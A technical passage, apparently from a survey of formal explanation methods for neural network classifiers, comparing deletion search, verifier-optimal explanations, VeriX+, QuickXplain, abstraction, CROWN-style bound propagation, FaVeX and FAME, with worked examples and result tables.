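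Retrying the pixel at the end of the search is unlikely to help, because more of the other pixels are free by then, which usually makes the check harder than the one that failed. A longer time limit also helps little. Liao and colleagues explain that the number of branches a verifier can process grows in proportion to the time, while the number it may need grows exponentially. If every branch has to be split again, doubling the limit lets the verifier handle only one more unstable ReLU. On their 500-ReLU network, raising the limit for α,β-CROWN from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of images it proved robust from 33% to 40%.

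An invalid proof is more dangerous than a timeout because it frees a pixel that has to stay fixed, so the explanation is no longer sufficient. An invalid counterexample only keeps a pixel that might be superfluous. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The guarantee that an explanation is sufficient therefore also depends on which verifier is used.

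De Palma and colleagues measured how much of an explanation consists of unresolved pixels when the networks are larger. They used two convolutional networks, CNN-3 with about 25,000 ReLUs and CNN-7 with about 230,000, and allowed 60 seconds per check. Even with FaVeX, their own faster search algorithm, a standard explanation took an average of 45 minutes to over seven hours per image, depending on the network and dataset.

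The search found no counterexample for any pixel it kept. For CNN-7 on MNIST, the explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, and each was kept because the verifier's result was inconclusive. These explanations are proved sufficient, but the results do not show that any particular pixel is needed.

(The average times come to between 11 and 35 seconds per unresolved pixel, so many of the checks must have ended without a verdict before the 60-second limit. If all of them had used the full minute, the searches would have taken even longer.)

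### Verifier-optimal explanations

De Palma and colleagues respond by changing what the search does after a failed check. Instead of fixing the pixel, their version labels it "unknown" and leaves it free during later checks, although the final explanation still includes it. The result, which they call a *verifier-optimal* explanation, divides the pixels into three groups:

- **Invariant** pixels can all vary together, and the verifier proves that the class stays the same.
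- **Unknown** pixels are those for which the verifier reaches no verdict when they vary together with the invariant pixels.
- **Counterfactual** pixels are those for which the verifier finds a counterexample when any one of them varies together with all the invariant and unknown pixels.

The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown pixels. It is sufficient because only the invariant pixels are free. If the verifier resolves every query, there are no unknown pixels and the explanation is subset-minimal in the usual sense.

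Leaving the unknown pixels free gives the verifier a larger region in which to look for counterexamples. This saves time because a check stops as soon as the verifier finds one. However, the search is unlikely to find more invariant pixels after the first unknown one, because a proof for a later pixel would also have to cover the unknown pixel, which the verifier has already failed to prove safe. It therefore helps to start with the pixels most likely to be invariant.

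The results below are averages over the first ten test images for CNN-3 and only the first three for CNN-7.

| Network and dataset | ε | Standard: pixels kept | Standard: time | Verifier-optimal: counterfactual + unknown | Verifier-optimal: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 0.25 | 248 | 45 min | 160 + 94 | 10 min |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 2 h 30 min | 210 + 252 | 19 min |
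| CNN-7, MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 3 h 59 min | 207 + 249 | 1 h 14 min |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 7 h 5 min | 467 + 266 | 1 h 49 min |

The new explanations are less than 3% larger and took between an eighth and a third of the time to compute. The samples are too small for precise estimates, but the change from no counterexamples to hundreds per image is unlikely to be due to chance.

The meaning of a counterfactual pixel is less clear, because the pixel can be superfluous. Each counterexample may also depend on changes to the unknown pixels, which the final explanation holds fixed. De Palma and colleagues nevertheless argue that counterfactual pixels are clearly decisive for the classification, and they show an MNIST digit on which these pixels suggest a recognisable change into another digit.

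This happens in the paper's own example, a medical classifier with nine features. The standard search timed out on feature 7, then proved that 8 could be freed, and ended with {6, 7, 9}. In the verifier-optimal search, feature 7 stays free after the timeout, and the verifier finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. The explanation becomes {6, 7, 8, 9}, with 7 labelled unknown and the other three counterfactual. Yet the standard search has already proved that {6, 7, 9} is sufficient, so 8 is not needed. The example also conflicts with the formal definition, which requires that the verifier cannot prove the class stays the same when any one feature of the explanation is freed along with the invariant ones. The verifier-optimal guarantee is therefore weaker than its name suggests, and weaker than subset-minimality.

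The division into counterfactual and unknown pixels also depends on the traversal order. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, three of the four orders that De Palma and colleagues tried gave explanations of almost the same size, between 729 and 736 pixels. But the average number of counterfactual pixels ranged from 467 to 522 on the same three images.

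## Keeping the guarantee with fewer or cheaper solver calls

Deletion search makes more checks than its result requires. Suppose it goes through n pixels and keeps k of them. Each of the k failed checks gives a counterexample showing that one pixel has to stay. All k counterexamples are necessary, because each changes only one pixel of the explanation and so cannot show that the others are needed. Of the n − k successful checks, only the last is necessary, since it proves that all the freed pixels can vary together. An MNIST explanation of 100 pixels therefore requires 100 counterexamples and one proof, but the search makes 784 checks to find them.

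A better traversal order lowers k, and testing pixels in batches merges some of the successful checks. Other methods reduce the computation in each check by shrinking the network, calculating bounds first or reusing work from the previous check. All of these methods keep the proof of sufficiency, and they also keep subset-minimality if the verifier decides every check.

### Choosing the order

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) ranks the pixels by sensitivity and tries the least sensitive first. To measure sensitivity, it changes one pixel at a time, either setting it to 0 or reversing its brightness, and records how much the network's confidence in the predicted class changes. The ranking takes about one run of the network per pixel. A poor ranking can make the explanation larger, but the explanation is still subset-minimal.

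On MNIST at ε = 0.05, explanations averaged 181 pixels with the sensitivity order and 294 with a random one. The difference was much smaller on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, with 357 pixels against 384 at ε = 0.005. The search took slightly longer with the sensitivity order on both datasets (175 seconds instead of 157 on MNIST). VeriX also returns the counterexample for each pixel it keeps, which shows what other class the pixel rules out. For one handwritten 1, some pixels ruled out an 8, and others a 5 or a 2.

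This ranking does not depend on ε. Suppose a perceptron gives weight −1 to a dark pixel with value 0.1, and weight 0.2 to a white pixel with value 1. Setting each to 0 changes the score by 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, so the dark pixel looks less important. But at ε = 0.3 the dark pixel can rise to 0.4 and lower the score by 0.3, while the white one can only fall to 0.7 and lower it by 0.06.

VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, ranks pixels by letting one at a time vary within ε and using bound propagation to calculate a lower bound on the predicted class's score (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*). The search starts with the pixels whose bound is highest.

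They tested this order on six networks with only 20 ReLUs each and averaged the results over the first 100 test images, leaving out those with an empty explanation. "FC" stands for a fully connected network and "CNN" for a convolutional one.

| Network | ε | Pixels, VeriX order | Pixels, VeriX+ order | Time, VeriX | Time, VeriX+ order, one by one | Time, VeriX+ order, binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
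| MNIST, FC | 0.05 | 187 | 180 | 92 s | 71 s | 28 s |
| MNIST, CNN | 0.05 | 106 | 101 | 439 s | 296 s | 42 s |
| GTSRB, FC | 0.01 | 529 | 334 | 615 s | 438 s | 150 s |
| GTSRB, CNN | 0.01 | 569 | 356 | 1,898 s | 1,431 s | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, FC | 0.01 | 589 | 466 | 438 s | 355 s | 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.01 | 665 | 554 | 1,617 s | 1,153 s | 371 s |

The new order removes more than a third of the pixels on GTSRB but only about 4% on MNIST. Wu and colleagues suspect the MNIST explanations were already close to the minimum, but they did not calculate a lower bound to confirm this.

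Part of the time saved comes from the order in which each check tests rival classes. Marabou, the verifier in both tools, tests them one at a time. VeriX+ starts with the rival that scored highest on the original image, because a counterexample is most likely to belong to that class, and a check can stop as soon as it finds one. With the old pixel order, this change alone cut the time by 9% to 36%. It doesn't speed up successful checks, which have to rule out every rival.

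Neither ranking captures interactions between pixels. In the three-pixel network with score x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 0.5 and image (1, 1, 1), setting any one pixel to 0 lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, and freeing any one pixel over its whole domain gives a lower bound of 0.5. All three pixels therefore tie under both rankings, but the search misses the minimum explanation {1} if it tries to free pixel 1 first.

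De Palma and colleagues rank pixels by a lower bound on the gap between the predicted class's score and the next-highest score, since a check succeeds only if that gap stays positive. They tested this ranking with α-CROWN, a comparatively tight form of bound propagation, on networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The explanations were 8% smaller than with the VeriX+ order on CIFAR-10 but 32% larger on MNIST. With simple interval arithmetic, the MNIST explanations were only 7% larger, so tighter bounds do not necessarily give a better order.

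The size of an explanation can also help indicate whether the prediction is correct. On the fully connected MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correctly classified digits and 399 for misclassified ones. Training the network to resist adversarial examples lowered the average for correctly classified digits to 128 pixels and raised the share of them with an empty explanation from 4% to 52%.

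### Testing pixels in batches

Binary search tries to free half of the pixels in one check. If the check succeeds, each of those pixels would also have passed individually, by monotonicity. The search then tries the other half. Whenever a group fails, the search splits it in two and deals with each part in turn, until it reaches single pixels that it either frees or keeps. If no check times out, it finds the same explanation as a one-by-one search with the same order.

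*QuickXplain*, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for finding conflicts among constraints, instead responds to a failure in the first half by testing the second half before splitting either. If the second half passes, the algorithm frees it and then returns to the first. It can therefore free later pixels before earlier ones, which may change the explanation.

On the three-pixel image (1, 1, 1), binary search and QuickXplain both start by trying to free pixels 1 and 2 together, which fails. Binary search then tests pixel 1 alone, frees it, and ends with {2, 3}. QuickXplain instead tests pixel 3 and frees it. With pixel 3 free, it cannot free pixel 1 but can free pixel 2, so it ends with {1}, the minimum explanation. QuickXplain takes five checks, compared with four for binary search and three for testing the pixels one by one.

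The next table shows how many checks the VeriX+ versions of both algorithms make for a row of eight pixels. The first column lists the pixels that must stay in the explanation, and all the others can be removed.

| Pixels that have to stay | One by one | Binary search | QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Only the last | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the first | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| The last four | 8 | 7 | 7 |
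| All eight | 8 | 11 | 14 |

Batches help when many removable pixels are next to each other in the order, which is another reason to put those pixels first. For 784 pixels, binary search needs 2 checks if no pixel has to stay and 1,295 if all do. QuickXplain needs 10 checks in the first case and 1,566 in the second.

In the VeriX+ experiments, binary search cut the time for the convolutional MNIST network from 296 seconds to 42. The explanations contained only 13% of the pixels, so most of the successful checks could be merged into a few large ones. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, binary search kept 554 of 1,024 pixels. Each kept pixel needs its own failed check, so binary search made more than half as many checks as the one-by-one search, yet it took only a third of the time. This is probably because successful checks take longer, since each has to rule out all nine rival classes.

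Wu and colleagues say that QuickXplain gives smaller explanations but takes longer. Their results support this only for the old pixel order, where QuickXplain reduced explanations for the convolutional GTSRB network from 569 pixels to 506. With the new order, it shortened explanations by less than one pixel on average on every network and took 13% to 33% longer than binary search. QuickXplain seems to help mainly when the pixel order is poor.

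Batching no longer saves time when most pixels have to stay in the explanation, because nearly every group then fails and the search has to split it down to single pixels. De Palma and colleagues saw this with CNN-7, their network with about 230,000 ReLUs, where explanations contain 58% of the pixels on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10. Binary search took 15% longer than testing pixels one by one on MNIST and 21% longer on CIFAR-10. A single failed batch can also be slow, because it frees many pixels at once and may run until the time limit.

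### Parallel checks and a lower bound on the minimum

*Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method called dichotomic search. It looks for the first pixel in the order that cannot be freed along with all the earlier ones, keeps that pixel, and starts again. Wu and colleagues object that restarting repeats work, and they report that this search always needed more checks than there were features. This is plausible because finding one such pixel among 784 takes about ten checks, so testing pixels one by one takes fewer checks once more than about 80 have to stay.

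Izza and colleagues also run checks in parallel, which suits this search because each computer can test a different stopping point. With ten computers, each round narrows the range to an eleventh of its previous size, instead of half with one computer. A search that takes one computer ten rounds then takes three, so ten computers finish about three times as fast.

Running searches in parallel can also bound how far an explanation is from the minimum size. Bassan and Katz (2023), in *Towards Formal XAI*, run two. One shrinks a sufficient explanation, whose current size is an upper bound on the minimum. The other looks for contrastive explanations of one or two pixels, which give a lower bound.

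Every sufficient explanation shares at least one pixel with each contrastive explanation. Suppose the second search finds 10 contrastive explanations of one pixel and 20 of two pixels, with no pixel in more than one of them. The minimum sufficient explanation then has at least 30 pixels. If the first search ends with an explanation of 45 pixels, it is at most 1.5 times as large as the minimum, even though the minimum itself is unknown.

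An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, but each check should be quick because few ReLUs are unstable when only two pixels are free. The method fails when changing the class takes many pixels. For the earlier classifier that needs at least 10 of 20 white pixels, the smallest contrastive explanation has 11 pixels. Searching single pixels and pairs finds nothing, so the lower bound is 0 although the minimum is 10. For the same reason, the bound may often be weak at the small distances common in image experiments.

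### Checking a smaller network

A check is usually faster on a smaller network, but the result has to hold for the original one. To meet both needs, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons in the same layer that behave alike over the allowed region. One neuron replaces each group, and its output is a range that covers the outputs of all the neurons in the group. The smaller network, called an *abstract network*, therefore gives each class a range of scores instead of a single score.

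For every allowed image, these ranges contain the original network's scores. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest, no other class can score higher in the original network. A set of pixels that is sufficient for the abstract network is therefore sufficient for the original. The converse does not always hold, because the error introduced by merging can make the ranges overlap even when no other class can outscore the predicted one in the original network.

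The paper illustrates this with a network that has three inputs and two classes. It assigns class 2 to the input (0, 1, 1).

| Fixed inputs | Network | Scores for class 1 | Scores for class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | sufficient |
| 2 and 3 | three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | sufficient |
| 3 | three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
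| 3 | two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | sufficient |

(The example simplifies the merging step. The full method adds error bounds that keep it sound.)

When the abstract network leaves a check undecided, the algorithm runs the original network on the apparent counterexample. If the class changes, the pixel has to stay in the explanation. If not, the algorithm *refines* the abstract network by splitting some of the merged neurons, as in the last row of the table, and tries again. At worst it ends up with the original network. The paper proves that the final explanation is the same as plain deletion search would find.

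Refinement adds checks, but most of them run on small networks. The experiments measured how long a complete search took on average and how many pixels were still fixed when a time limit stopped the search.

| Dataset | Full search, original network | Full search, with abstraction | Time limit | Pixels left, original network | Pixels left, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
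| CIFAR-10 | 31 min | 20 min | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 6 h 32 min | 2 h 51 min | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

An explanation from an interrupted search is sufficient but may contain pixels that the search did not get to the point of trying to free. Explanation sizes also varied widely between images. On GTSRB, the standard deviation with abstraction was 234 pixels, slightly more than the mean.

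Using one abstract network throughout works less well than refining it during the search. With 10% of the neurons, the MNIST explanations still had 507 pixels after 100 seconds because the ranges were too wide to free many pixels. With 90%, they had 373 because each check took too long. The best fixed size was 50%, at 286 pixels, compared with 204 when the search could refine the network.

### Calculating bounds before calling a MILP solver

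Bound propagation takes much less computation than a complete check, but explanations found with it alone may not be minimal. When Wu and colleagues replaced VeriX's complete checks with it, MNIST explanations grew from 181 pixels to 331. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) call a MILP solver whenever the bounds are inconclusive, so their method returns the same explanations as plain MILP.

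For each pixel, they first use interval arithmetic to calculate a range for every neuron. If the predicted class's lowest score is above every rival's highest, they free the pixel without calling the solver. Their small example is a network with two inputs, set to 0.7 and 0.2. When only the second input is free, the ranges are 1.1 to 1.7 for the predicted class and 0.4 to 1.0 for its rival, so the second input can be freed without a solver call. When only the first is free, the ranges are 0.2 to 1.0 and −0.3 to 0.5. These overlap, so the solver has to decide.

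The intervals help even then. They are usually narrower than bounds calculated for all possible images, because many pixels are still fixed. Gomes and colleagues use them to tighten the limits l and u in the big-M encoding and to remove the switch of every ReLU they show to be stable. On MNIST this removed about 60% of the switches.

They tested the method over the whole domain, with networks far smaller than those in robustness research. These are the total times for explaining 20 MNIST images:

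| Network | MILP alone | Intervals, then MILP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | 1,456 s | 2,444 s |
| 4 layers of 10 neurons | 5,268 s | 2,900 s |
| 6 layers of 8 neurons | 9,171 s | 2,513 s |

On the smallest network, calculating intervals and rewriting constraints took more time than it saved in the solver. These steps start to save time overall as the solver's problems become harder. The largest saving was 89%, on a dataset of 8-by-8-pixel digits and a network with six layers of 12 neurons.

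Intervals can show that a pixel may go but never that it has to stay, so each pixel in the explanation still needs a solver call. (Gomes and colleagues put the solver's total time for the 20 MNIST images on the largest network at 0.13 seconds. That seems too low for so many calls, so the overall times are a safer comparison.)

Splitting a feature's range in half and checking each half separately also tightens the bounds. In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) did this for up to three features, which reduced explanation time by up to 40% on tabular data but slowed the search on some datasets.

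### FaVeX: reusing work between checks

Consecutive checks in deletion search are almost identical, because each frees only one more pixel than the last successful one. De Palma and colleagues' FaVeX algorithm uses this similarity to speed up both the proofs and the search for counterexamples. It also limits the time lost when batching no longer helps.

FaVeX starts with binary search but gives each batch only a tenth of the usual time limit. Once a check on a single pixel fails or times out, it tests the remaining pixels one by one. This works because the pixels most likely to be removable come first, so long runs of removable pixels are rare after that point.

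To speed up proofs, FaVeX stores the leaves of the branch-and-bound search tree. Each leaf is a combination of on/off decisions for certain ReLUs, such as "ReLU 13 off and ReLU 11 on". The next check starts from these leaves instead of repeating the same splits. This is sound because the leaves together cover every on/off pattern, whichever pixels are free. The verifier still has to prove that no leaf contains a counterexample in the new, larger region.

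The search for counterexamples starts from the image that came closest to changing the class in the previous check. It varies only the newly freed pixels, trying 128 starting points in parallel. In the three-pixel example, suppose the previous check freed pixel 1 and found that (0, 1, 1), with score 0.5, came closest. To test whether pixel 2 can also be freed, the search keeps the other two values and varies only pixel 2. It finds (0, 0, 1), which has score −0.5 and is therefore a counterexample. If this quick search finds nothing, the verifier runs as usual, so the guarantee does not depend on the search.

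The gains are large on two small fully connected networks, one with two hidden layers of 10 neurons and one with two of 50.

| Network and dataset | ε | Pixels kept | One by one | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10, MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 2 × 10, GTSRB | 0.05 | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 2 × 50, MNIST | 0.2 | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 2 × 50, GTSRB | 0.1 | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
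| 2 × 50, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

De Palma and colleagues report that FaVeX is up to 13 times as fast as binary search on the smaller network and up to 16 times as fast on the larger one. Compared with testing pixels one by one, it is up to 20 and 34 times as fast, respectively. On MNIST, it is only about three times as fast as binary search.

They also added the three techniques to binary search one at a time. The next table compares two of the small-network results with those for CNN-7. The CNN-7 searches used ε = 0.25 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and computed verifier-optimal explanations, which leave pixels free after a timeout.

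| Method | 2 × 50, GTSRB | 2 × 50, CIFAR-10 | CNN-7, MNIST | CNN-7, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 688 s | 468 s | 7,980 s | 6,869 s |
| Binary search | 477 s | 198 s | 9,165 s | 8,284 s |
| + reuse of leaves | 275 s | 111 s | 9,116 s | 8,231 s |
| + restricted counterexample search | 55 s | 25 s | 5,407 s | 8,305 s |
| + switch to one by one (FaVeX) | 30 s | 14 s | 4,447 s | 6,533 s |

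On the small network, reusing leaves cuts the time by more than 40%, and the restricted counterexample search makes the remaining computation four to five times as fast. On CNN-7, reusing leaves saves less than 1%. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the large number of ReLUs, which makes a split that helped one check unlikely to help the next. On the smaller convolutional network, CNN-3, storing an unlimited number of leaves even raised the average time on MNIST from 613 seconds to 786.

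The restricted counterexample search still helps CNN-7 on MNIST, where it also increases the average number of pixels with a counterexample from 151 to 196, but it saves no time on CIFAR-10. Only the switch to one-by-one testing speeds up the search on every combination of large network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, the switch mostly undoes the slowdown from binary search. The complete algorithm is 5% faster there than testing every pixel in turn, but this difference may not mean much because it is an average over three images.

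### Why the worst case remains exponential

None of these methods can avoid the hardness of the sufficiency check. A subset-minimal explanation is empty if the network keeps its class for every allowed image, and contains at least one pixel otherwise. Finding one therefore also decides whether the network is robust at the image, which is a coNP-complete problem. Unless P equals NP, no choice of order, batches or reused work can guarantee a subset-minimal explanation in polynomial time on every network.

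Each method can still take exponential time, but at a different step. Abstraction may have to refine the abstract network until it is back to the original size. Interval bounds may settle none of the checks, leaving them all to the MILP solver. With stored leaves, the verifier doesn't have to repeat old splits, but freeing another pixel can make more ReLUs unstable, and each new split can double the number of leaves.

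Even in the best case for batching, one proof has to cover all the freed pixels at once, which is usually one of the hardest checks in the search. FaVeX's average time per MNIST digit rose from 21 seconds on the network with 20 ReLUs to 74 minutes on CNN-7, although the distances differed and the longer searches still left many pixels undecided.

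## Replacing the solver with bound propagation

When a complete verifier times out on most of the difficult pixels, the search loses its minimality guarantee and still takes hours. Some methods therefore use bound propagation instead of a solver for every sufficiency check. Each check then takes polynomial time and either proves sufficiency or returns "unknown". It never produces a counterexample, so the search can prove that pixels are removable but not that any pixel is needed.

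### Interval bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation gives every neuron a range of values. A fixed pixel starts with a range of zero width, and a free pixel with its allowed range. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes each range by its centre and radius. A layer with weights W and constants b turns the centres c into Wc + b and the radii r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with 0. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

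Take the three-pixel network with score x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 0.5 and the image (1, 1, 1). If only pixel 1 is fixed, the ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, its output between 0 and 1, and the score between 0.5 and 1.5. The score is always positive, so {1} is sufficient.

Such a proof is sound because each range contains every value the neuron can take. But separate ranges do not record that two neurons depend on the same pixels, so the final range may include scores that no image produces. Mao and colleagues show this with a small network whose two inputs vary between −1 and 1. The rival's score minus the predicted class's score never exceeds −0.3, so the class cannot change. The interval bound on this difference is 0.6, so the check is inconclusive.

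### Linear bounds

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, bounds the score by weighted sums of the pixels instead of constants. For an unstable ReLU whose input h lies between l and u, it uses two straight lines:

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line's slope, α, can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines. To find a lower bound, it uses the lower line where the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative. A stable ReLU is already linear, so replacing it introduces no error. When only pixels are left, the bound is a linear function of them, as in a perceptron, and setting each free pixel to the appropriate end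 of its range gives the lowest value.

This helps when terms cancel. For ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q), with p and q each between −r and r, intervals gave an upper bound of 4r, although the true maximum is 2r. Both ReLU inputs lie between −2r and 2r, so the upper lines are (p + q + 2r)/2 and (p − q + 2r)/2. The q terms cancel when the lines are added, leaving p + 2r, which is at most 3r. If the class changed only above 2.5r, CROWN still could not prove that it stays the same.

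*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) points out that the upper line is the same as in the linear relaxation of the big-M encoding. That relaxation also keeps both lower limits on the ReLU's output y, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ h. CROWN keeps only one lower line, so it doesn't need to solve a linear program, but its bound can be looser. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

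For a network with m layers of n neurons, CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ steps. One backward pass through the network takes about mn³ steps, and CROWN needs one for every layer because the lines for each ReLU depend on l and u. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. CROWN-IBP, which usually gives looser bounds, takes l and u from intervals instead and needs only the final backward pass. Its number of steps therefore grows linearly with depth rather than quadratically, according to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024).

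α-CROWN treats every α as adjustable and improves them by gradient descent. Every choice between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the calculation can stop after any number of steps and still be sound. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that α-CROWN underlies the top two verifiers in each of the two preceding VNN-COMP competitions. They also point out that these tools compute in floating-point arithmetic, so their proofs hold only up to rounding error.

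### Deletion search with bounds

The explanation a search returns can depend on the choice of line. Suppose deletion search tests the three pixels in the order 2, 3, 1, using CROWN for each check.

| Pixel to free | Range of the ReLU's input | Lowest score with y ≥ h | Lowest score with y ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 (stable) | 0.5, so free it | 0.5, so free it |
| 3 | −1 to 1 (unstable) | −0.5, so keep it | 0.5, so free it |
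| 1 | 0 to 1 if pixel 3 stayed fixed, otherwise −1 to 1 | −0.5, so keep it | −0.5, so keep it |
| **Explanation** | | {1, 3} | {1} |

The line y ≥ h allows a ReLU output of −1, which is impossible. The search therefore keeps pixel 3 and ends with {1, 3}, which is sufficient but not subset-minimal. With the line y ≥ 0, the search ends with {1}, the minimum explanation. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects y ≥ h here because u and |l| are both 1. With α-CROWN, the lowest score in the second row is 0.5 − α, so gradient descent lowers α and the proof succeeds as soon as α is below 0.5.

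Intervals also prove that {1} is sufficient, so the more elaborate method is not always tighter. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) describes intervals as linear bounds in which every line is flat. CROWN can do worse than intervals if it uses a sloping line where a flat one would be better. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports an extreme case of this in a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to have tight interval bounds. Intervals gave an average lower bound of 2.13 on the predicted class's lead over the other classes, while CROWN-IBP gave −12.0. With lines that are never looser than flat ones, CROWN-IBP reached 2.15.

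Inconclusive checks make explanations larger but never unsound, as in the VeriX test by Wu and colleagues. Unless P equals NP, every sound polynomial-time method will give inconclusive checks on some networks.

### FAME's batch certificate

Deletion search with bounds still frees one pixel at a time, or one batch at a time in a fixed order. FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanation), the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, also uses the bounds to choose the batch. "Abstract" refers to abstract interpretation, the theory of computing with sets that enclose all possible values.

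Checking pixels separately cannot justify freeing them as a batch, as pixels 1 and 2 of the three-pixel network showed. Because the pixels' effects on a linear bound add up, the bound shows how much of the predicted class's lead each pixel uses up, which a yes-or-no answer for each pixel does not.

FAME first computes a linear upper bound on each rival's score minus the predicted class's score, valid over a region in which many pixels may vary. For rival i, let bᵢ be the value of this bound at the original image. Let cᵢⱼ be the most that pixel j can add to it. If the pixel's weight in the bound is positive, cᵢⱼ is the weight times the distance from the pixel's actual value up to its highest allowed value. If the weight is negative, it is the size of the weight times the distance down to the lowest allowed value. For a set A of pixels, the *batch certificate* is

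Φ(A) = the largest value, over all rivals i, of bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ, summed over the pixels j in A.

If Φ(A) ≤ 0, no rival can overtake the predicted class while only the pixels in A vary, so the remaining pixels are a sufficient explanation. (Φ = 0 would allow a tie. The paper's own definition of robustness requires a strict lead, so the condition should be Φ(A) < 0.)

The three-pixel network has one rival, whose lead is −s. If the bound has to hold over the whole domain, each of the two lower lines gives its own certificate.

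| Lower line | Upper bound on −s | b | c₁, c₂, c₃ | What can be freed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ h | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ | −1.5 | 1, 1, 1 | any one pixel | the other two |
| y ≥ 0 | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | pixels 2 and 3 | {1} |

With the first line, Φ is −0.5 for any single pixel and 0.5 for any pair. With the second line, freeing pixels 2 and 3 does not reduce the lead, so Φ({2, 3}) is −0.5, and adding pixel 1 raises it to 0.5. One bound calculation is therefore enough to find the minimum explanation, without testing any pixel separately.

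### Choosing the batch

FAME frees as many pixels as possible while keeping Φ at or below 0. This is a knapsack problem in which each rival class has a capacity of −bᵢ and pixel j takes up cᵢⱼ of it. With two classes there is only one capacity, so it is optimal to free the pixels with the smallest cᵢⱼ until no more fit. With more classes, a pixel may use little of one capacity and much of another, and the problem is NP-hard.

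A MILP solver can find the best batch, but the worst-case running time is then no longer polynomial. The alternative is a greedy rule. For each pixel, Boumazouza and colleagues calculate the share of each rival's capacity that freeing it would use, and take the largest share. They then go through the pixels from the lowest value to the highest, freeing each one that still fits.

Their example has two rivals, with capacities 10 and 20. Freeing each of three pixels would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of these capacities, so the largest share of either capacity that each pixel would use is 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, respectively. The rule frees the third pixel and then the first, which together use (5, 11). Freeing the second as well would use 12 of the first capacity, which is over the limit of 10, so that pixel stays fixed.

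The greedy rule can miss the best batch. Suppose both capacities are 10 and the pixels use (4, 4), (9, 1) and (1, 9). The rule frees the first pixel, after which neither of the others fits. Without the first pixel, the other two would fit together exactly.

### Limiting how many pixels vary

Bounds that hold when every pixel can vary are often very loose. If some bᵢ is positive, Φ is positive even for the empty set, so FAME cannot free any pixels. A smaller region gives tighter bounds, but the obvious way to define one is to choose in advance which pixels may vary, which is what the search is meant to determine.

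FAME instead limits the number of pixels that may vary to some m, without specifying which. To find the lowest input a first-layer ReLU can receive under this limit, it subtracts only the m largest possible reductions from the original input. In the earlier example, where the input is 1 and each free pixel lowers it by at most 0.025, the ReLU is stable at m = 40 and causes no error. With all 784 pixels of an MNIST image free, the input could fall to −18.6. The resulting certificate is valid for any batch of up to m pixels.

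A small m gives tight bounds but allows only a small batch, so FAME tries every m from 1 to the number of pixels still fixed and keeps the largest batch. It then repeats the process with a new region, in which the pixels it has already freed may vary along with at most m others. This region can be much smaller than the one used to find the first batch. For example, if m was 400 but FAME could free only 100 pixels, the next round can start from those 100 and let only a few others vary at a time. The bounds are then tighter, so FAME may be able to free pixels that it could not free before.

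The sum in the certificate must include the pixels freed in earlier rounds. The paper's pseudocode appears to restart the sum from zero each round, which would be unsound. In the three-pixel network, one round could then free pixel 1 and the next pixel 2, leaving only {3}, which is not sufficient. The soundness proof covers the complete set of freed pixels, so this may be a mistake only in the pseudocode.

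When a round frees no pixels, FAME tests the remaining ones one at a time with CROWN. After freeing a pixel, it starts again from the first remaining one, and it stops when a complete pass frees none.

### Counting the calculations

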